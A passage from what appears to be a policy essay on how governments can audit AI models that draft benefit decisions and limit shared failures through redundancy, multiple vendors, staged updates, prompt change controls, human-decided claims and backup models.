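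Reviewers, auditors and appeal bodies could also blame the wrong person. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an obviously incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An agency can likewise blame a model's error on the official who signed the refusal. If the ombudsman accepts that explanation, he may recommend retraining the official and never examine the model.

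Courts can order an agency to disclose evidence, but they usually decide whether one person received a lawful decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

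The same reasoning could protect a faulty benefits model. An official might sincerely tell the court that she would have refused the warehouse worker's claim even without the model. To prove her wrong, the worker's lawyer would need to find similar claims that officials had decided without it, and there might be none if every office used it.

### Running the model on test cases

A model is much easier to test than an official. An auditor can run a model on thousands of files, change one detail and run it again, whereas an examiner asked to judge the same claim twice may remember her first answer. If the auditor uses a separate copy of the model, wrong answers in the test won't harm any claimant.

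Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 old claims and has people rewrite each claimant's statement in clumsy English without changing the facts. When the model decides the rewritten claims, it switches from approval to refusal on 60 and from refusal to approval on 20. If the wording made no difference, the 80 changes should split about evenly, and the chance of a split this uneven would be less than 1 in 100,000. The auditor has found a bias against clumsy English without knowing the right decision on any claim. Interviews with officials probably wouldn't reveal it.

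An auditor who rewrites the statements in a file and compares the model's decisions can only find differences between versions. If the model underrates everyone's back pain equally, this test will miss the error. To find it, the auditor needs people to decide some of the claims without the model. Another model used to mark the answers could make the same error.

Chanda and colleagues' study illustrates the difference in scale. The 46 doctors made 736 decisions, while five models gave more than 22,000 answers, because each was tested on 2,207 questions both with and without the ability to look up sources. That was enough to look for weaknesses by type of disease. For example, GPT-5 improved slightly overall when it used sources but did about one point worse on common inflammatory conditions.

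Their study also shows two problems an auditor would face. A model may have seen the test questions during training, so the researchers ran a second test using case reports published after the models' training ended. They also left out more than half of the questions in the first set because the system had not found enough evidence to answer them. An auditor who did the same with benefit claims could leave out the people with the thinnest medical records, who may be the most likely to get a wrong decision.

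An auditor also has to know which groups to compare. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) sorted test cases by their existing labels and found sizeable groups on which a model often failed. But methods for finding such groups automatically need to improve. Earlier attempts to stop people from overrelying on a model by teaching them its weak spots had also not fully succeeded. An agency that learned its model was bad at back injury claims might do better to stop using the model for those claims than to warn its officials.

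Auditors can also test the checkers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific manuscripts, such as a reversed trend or a number that contradicted a table, to see whether AI reviewers would catch them. An agency could similarly measure how many errors its officials catch by slipping drafts with known errors into their work, as long as it stopped those drafts before they reached claimants.

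### The access an auditor needs

An outside auditor who has only a public chatbot can do little of this, even if the chatbot uses the same weights, because the agency's prompt and documents may change the answers.

| What the auditor needs | Who usually has it | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | Vendor or cloud host | To run the same claims again |
| System prompt, settings and reference documents | Agency, platform operator and vendor | To reproduce the drafts and change one thing at a time |
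| Logs of versions, drafts and final decisions | Agency or platform operator | To find everyone a fault affected and see how often officials changed a draft |
| Closed case files | Agency | To test the model on real claims |
| Decisions that people made without the model | Agency, if it collects any | To find errors that the model makes on every file |

The logs are an advantage over human offices because an auditor who discovers a fault can search every draft from the same model version. In a human office, no database records which examiners privately distrusted claims of back pain.

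Agencies have good reasons to protect these materials, since the files contain medical records and a fraudster could use the prompt to write a more convincing false claim. They can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Disability News Service's *Information Commission orders DWP to release secret report* (2026) covers an order for DWP to release an internal report on the quality of telephone assessments for PIP. GSA's new contract clause lets US officials test purchased models at any time, but does not give claimants' lawyers or university researchers that right.

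The vendor may also retire the model. An auditor who arrives two years later could then still read the refusals, but could not test whether a different description of the same injury would have led to an approval.

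## Ways to limit shared failure, and what they cost

An agency can limit how far a fault spreads before reviewers notice it. For example, it can divide claims between several models or process some claims without a model. Most such measures use two systems for work that one could do, which governments often regard as waste.

### Landau's defence of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He described an emergency landing after which the pilot told him that something had been wrong with the rudder but other features of the plane had made up for it. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are "very redundant".

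*DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes a writer who thought government needed spare parts, because nobody could detect the errors of an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". He saw every plan as an experiment, so he wanted managers to run several competing approaches separately and compare them. The article applies this to the F-35 fighter, arguing that the Pentagon cannot tell how well a single programme is doing without an alternative. A government that sent every benefit claim through one model would have the same problem.

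Spare parts can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. In a passage quoted by fs.blog, Jonathan Bendor, who studied redundancy in government, imagined a car whose brake circuits each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. With two independent circuits, the chance of having no brakes is 1 in 100, and with three it is 1 in 1,000.

An office that knows a second office will check its work may be less careful, which weakens the protection. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) criticised earlier research for ignoring such reactions and analysed agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort. Having a second AI model check the drafts won't make the first model less careful, but the official who signs them may read them less closely.

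### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The brake example also assumes that the circuits don't share a weakness. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption for software. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

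Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

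Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, and they thought duplication might still provide the reliability needed if engineers used more versions than the theory of independent failures suggests.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Among the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different AI systems and both failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs had used the wrong kind of circle in a calculation.

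Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one terrible program caused more than half of all failures, so outvoting it accounted for much of the improvement. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, probably because of the common mistake about circles. An agency can expect voting to protect it better against one bad model than against a mistake that most models make.

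Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. This suggests that an agency could prevent some of them cheaply by clarifying its rules. If five models misread the same rule about back pain, the agency may do better to rewrite the rule than to buy a sixth model.

### Splitting claims between vendors

Suppose that each year a vendor has a 2% chance of a break-in that compromises its model. If the whole government uses one vendor, there is a 2% chance each year that a break-in affects every claim. With five vendors that handle equal shares of the claims and have independent risks, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 9.6%, but the chance that all five vendors have one in the same year is about 3 in a billion. The expected share of claims affected is 2% either way.

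Real vendors may share weaknesses, such as several relying on the same cloud company to host their models. The last two rows of this table assume that part of each vendor's 2% risk comes from an event that would affect all five at once.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one vendor is affected | Chance that all claims are affected |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Five vendors, independent risks | 9.6% | 3 in a billion |
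| Five vendors, a tenth of the risk in common | 8.9% | 1 in 500 |
| Five vendors, half of the risk in common | 5.9% | 1 in 100 |

Even if only a tenth of the risk is common to all vendors, a failure that affects everything is about 600,000 times more likely than with independent vendors, and a tenth as likely as with one vendor. After the first few vendors, a government would therefore gain more by finding and removing what they share than by adding another.

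Prue points out that most advanced models run on chips from one company, Nvidia, and suggests requiring alternatives. The Pentagon set a precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s by requiring that at least two factories be able to make each critical chip. This protected the supply of chips, but it could not protect against a design flaw if both factories made the same design. Similarly, an agency that buys one model through two cloud companies has some protection against losing access to the model, but not against a flaw in the model itself.

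Splitting claims can also make the average result worse. If the fifth vendor has a 10% chance of a break-in instead of 2%, the expected share of claims affected rises from 2% to 3.6%. The agency also has to test five models, adapt its instructions to each and track five sets of updates. Claimants with the same injury may get different answers depending on which vendor handles their claims.

An agency can use its second vendor where the first is most likely to repeat its own mistake. If one vendor's model drafted the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim, another vendor's model could help with the reconsideration. That would give her a better chance of a correct decision, although models from different companies make many of the same errors.

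### Lotteries for borderline applicants

Some public services have too few places for everyone who deserves one. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that agencies should then hold lotteries instead of always choosing the people a model ranks highest. They build on the philosopher John Broome's view that a person with a slightly weaker claim to something scarce should still have some chance of getting it. If two patients need the same kidney and have 51% and 49% chances of survival, giving the second patient no chance of getting it seems unfair.

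The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery could give the resource to someone with a far weaker claim. Jain and colleagues would therefore restrict the lottery to borderline cases.

 

Suppose 400 people apply for 100 places on a job training scheme. Under one version of this proposal, the 50 highest-ranked applicants get places, and the next 100 enter a lottery for the remaining 50 places, with better odds for those ranked higher.

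A partial lottery makes the choices only slightly worse, because a model's ranking near the cut-off is not very reliable. The researchers tested it on Swiss records of unemployed people, trying to pick those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was correct about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered that by less than one percentage point. In a simulation with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that reduced the value of the choices by about 2% cut the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%.

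The argument for lotteries applies only to scarce resources. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the facts and not by comparison with others. The same reasoning applies to disability benefits, because a worker who meets the legal test has a right to her benefit and a lottery that refused it would wrong her.

### Choosing a model at random

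An agency could instead choose at random which of several equally accurate models drafts each decision. Suppose again that 1,000 people each apply to three programmes, and each programme wrongly refuses 10% of them. If all three programmes use copies of one model, they refuse the same 100 people. If each programme draws at random from three models with independent errors, about 18 people are refused by all three. If each programme always uses a different one of the three models, only one person is. Agencies that can coordinate should therefore assign a different model to each programme, although random selection also makes it harder for a fraudster to tailor a false claim to a particular model.

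The lottery treats like cases differently, which is the obvious objection to it. *Noise*, the book by Kahneman and his co-authors, criticises human offices for the same thing. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) repeats a comparison between arbitrary models and a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. A defender of lotteries can reply that an agency choosing one of several equally good models also makes an arbitrary choice, and applies it to everybody. But this doesn't help a claimant who is refused because of the model she happened to draw. For benefits that people have a right to, it would be fairer to run two models on each claim and send disagreements to an official, if the agency can afford the staff.

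Random assignment can also show whether the choice of model matters. In a field experiment on selective college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomly varied which of two equally accurate models supplied the scores each reviewer saw. A benefits agency could use the same method to learn whether its officials' final decisions depend on which model wrote the draft.

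### Releasing updates slowly

CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to every customer at once and began releasing such updates in stages only afterwards. An agency can also release a new version of its model in stages, starting with a random 5% of claims.

Suppose the agency decides 19,000 claims a week and normally approves 40%, but the new version wrongly refuses an extra five of every 100 claims. After about 400 decisions, the drop in the approval rate is twice the typical random variation. The new version reaches that number within hours in a full release, where it handles every claim, or within three days in a staged release, where it handles 5%. Either way, it has wrongly refused about 20 people by then. If officials then take four weeks to investigate and withdraw it, it wrongly refuses another 3,800 people in the full release, but only about 190 in the staged one.

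The other 95% of claims also provide a comparison. If approvals fall for both versions in the same week, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in who is applying.

When a new version corrects a fault, staging makes most claimants wait for the correction. It also gives weaker protection against intruders. The malicious code in SolarWinds' update did nothing for about two weeks after installation, so a two-week trial might have missed it.

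An agency can avoid unexpected changes in its model's behavior by staying on one version, but it then keeps that version's known flaws, and the vendor will eventually retire it. To be able to reverse an update, the agency has to keep the earlier version available, along with the prompt and documents used with it. Restoring the old weights with a new prompt could produce a combination that nobody has tested.

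### Controlling changes to instructions

Many edits to a prompt take only minutes, so an agency needs rules that slow them down. It could require the editor to give a reason, test the new wording on a fixed set of closed claims and get approval from people in different offices. It could then publish the wording and the test results.

The test can reveal a change that would take weeks to show up in ordinary statistics. Suppose an editor adds an instruction to "give appropriate weight to objective evidence", and the agency runs 2,000 closed claims with and without it. Twenty claims switch from approval to refusal and none switch the other way. If the wording had no consistent effect, the chance of such a one-sided result would be less than 1 in 500,000. The approvers would know that the change makes decisions stricter before it reached anyone. Twenty claims in 2,000 is a one-point fall in the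 approval rate, which took nearly ten weeks to detect in the earlier example of an office deciding 1,000 claims a week.

The fixed set should include extra claims from small groups, because a group that makes up 1% of claimants would otherwise contribute only 20 of the 2,000. Staff should also replace some claims regularly, or editors may learn to write prompts that do well on the test and badly elsewhere.

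Approval rules can fail. xAI promised to review changes to Grok's prompt, but two months later an update restored old instructions that caused a worse failure. An agency should therefore test restored wording as carefully as new wording.

The rules would also delay urgent repairs. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing its prompt, which would have taken longer if three people had to sign off on the change. An agency could let one official restore the last approved configuration but require several people to approve anything new. Publishing the prompt used for fraud checks might help fraudsters, so the agency might give it only to an outside auditor.

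### Keeping some claims with people

An agency can give a random share of claims to officials who never see the model's drafts. Of all these measures, this one most directly addresses Landau's worry about undetectable errors, because it gives auditors the comparison they need to find a mistake the model makes on every file, such as underrating everyone's back pain.

Suppose the agency decides a million claims a year and assigns 5% of them to human examiners. If each examiner decides 1,000 claims a year, the agency needs 50 examiners. If they err in 5% of cases and the model errs in 4%, the agency pays 50 salaries and makes about 500 more wrong decisions a year than if the model decided every claim. Those errors harm claimants, and the agency has to weigh that harm against the chance of missing a much larger fault in the model. A bad version that erred in 14% of cases would make about 100,000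 more errors a year than one that erred in 4%.

The claims that officials decide have to be chosen at random. Managers will be tempted to give officials only the hardest claims, where their judgment is most useful, but then nobody can fairly compare their decisions with the model's. Even with a random selection, a difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the officials may have their own shared prejudices. Other people would need to re-examine a sample of the claims to find out.

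The 50 examiners are also a reserve if the model becomes unavailable. In the earlier example, the 200 people who checked drafts could decide 3,800 claims a week without the model. Fifty more would raise this to about 4,800, still a quarter of the normal load. The examiners might be more valuable as trainers, since officials who only approve drafts may forget how to decide a claim from the beginning.

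### A second model for audits and emergencies

An auditor who uses a different vendor's model can check far more claims than she could read. Suppose the agency's model wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 claimants, and the auditor's model repeats 18 of those errors (60%) and flags the other 12. Suppose it also wrongly flags 30 correct decisions. The auditor then reads 42 files instead of 1,000 and finds 12 errors.

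The remaining 18 stay hidden because both models agree on them. The second model therefore reduces the auditor's work but can't replace her, and she should also read a random sample of the claims the models agree on.

The same model could serve as a backup if the agency rehearses switching to it. The State Department's StateChat and the Pentagon's Maven system both had more than one model, but only StateChat switched away from Claude quickly. An agency won't know whether it can switch quickly until it tries.

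The agency could start by having the backup draft decisions that nobody sends, then comparing them with the usual drafts. That would reveal missing documents or a sudden change in approval rates without affecting claimants. It would not show whether staff could handle a switch to the backup, so the agency might also use the backup for real claims for one week in each quarter. Over a year, about 8% of claimants would have their claims processed with the backup. The agency also needs programming access to both models, which Garland says the cheapest federal deals generally left out.

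### What governments required in late 2026

US policy focuses more on replacing a vendor than on using several. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to consider whether they can move their data and whether products will work together, to avoid costly dependence on one vendor. AGORA's summary of the memo, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, describes its aims as efficiency, competition and low cost to the taxpayer. An agency could meet these aims by buying one model on terms that let it change vendors later. The memo does not require agencies to keep a second model ready or rehearse a switch.

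Under the budget office's December 2025 memo on "unbiased" AI, a vendor that adapts another company's model may have to disclose to agencies the system prompts, fine-tuning and filters it adds, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Agencies must make compliance with the memo a condition of payment and be able to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The memo does not apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

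In October 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording for these requirements (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). One of the documents acknowledges that the information a contractor has will depend on its relationship with the model's developer. A contractor that rents a model may know little about its training. GSA's clause also requires a vendor to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model. The notice gives an agency time to test the new model, but the clause does not require the agency to test old claims.

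These disclosures go to the agency that buys the model. The rules do not require the agency to publish its own prompts or have several people approve them. The rules might also make models more alike if every vendor adjusts its products to satisfy one government's idea of neutrality.

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, systems that public bodies use to decide eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk and must keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act also allows their makers to use backups to make them more robust. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. Even when they do, an agency will be able to use one model for all its decisions.

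### Measures that a government can switch off

Most of these measures work better against accidents and intruders than against the people who run the government, because someone who controls the whole system can also control its backups.

| Measure | How a government could get around it |
|---|---|
| Several vendors | Put the same instruction in every model's prompt |
| Random choice of model | Remove the models that give unwelcome answers |
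| Staged updates | Declare the trial a success, or skip it |
| Several approvals | Appoint approvers who will agree |
| Claims kept with people | Give the officials the same order, or dismiss them |
| Auditor with another model | Choose the auditor, or withhold the files |
| Backup vendor | Use it to replace a vendor that refuses an order |

The measures still make capture harder, because a government has to take more steps and involve more people, who may object or leave records. But making five edits is not much harder than making one if the same person can make them all. If three approvers each have a 5% chance of accepting an improper change and decide independently, all three would accept it once in 8,000 times. If one minister can dismiss all three, the chance may be close to 5%.

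Protection against capture therefore depends on who controls the backup systems and the auditors. An auditor who answers to the legislature and has her own budget is harder to silence than one who works for the agency. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems for particular government functions, and whether its members could judge the systems' safety well enough to do so. They also ask how inspectors general can monitor the executive branch adequately while remaining independent of a president who increasingly controls it.

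Giving outsiders a veto also has drawbacks. A legislature controlled by the opposition could block a lawful change that voters had chosen, and an urgent correction might wait for months. One compromise is to give outsiders the right to see and test every change but not to block it. They could then alert the courts, although some claimants would lose their benefits before a judge acted.

State agencies make most initial decisions on American disability benefits under federal rules, and a shared model could remove that separation. If each state chose its own model and controlled its own prompt, a federal official who wanted an improper change would need many states to cooperate. But the warehouse worker's chances of approval would depend more on where she lived.
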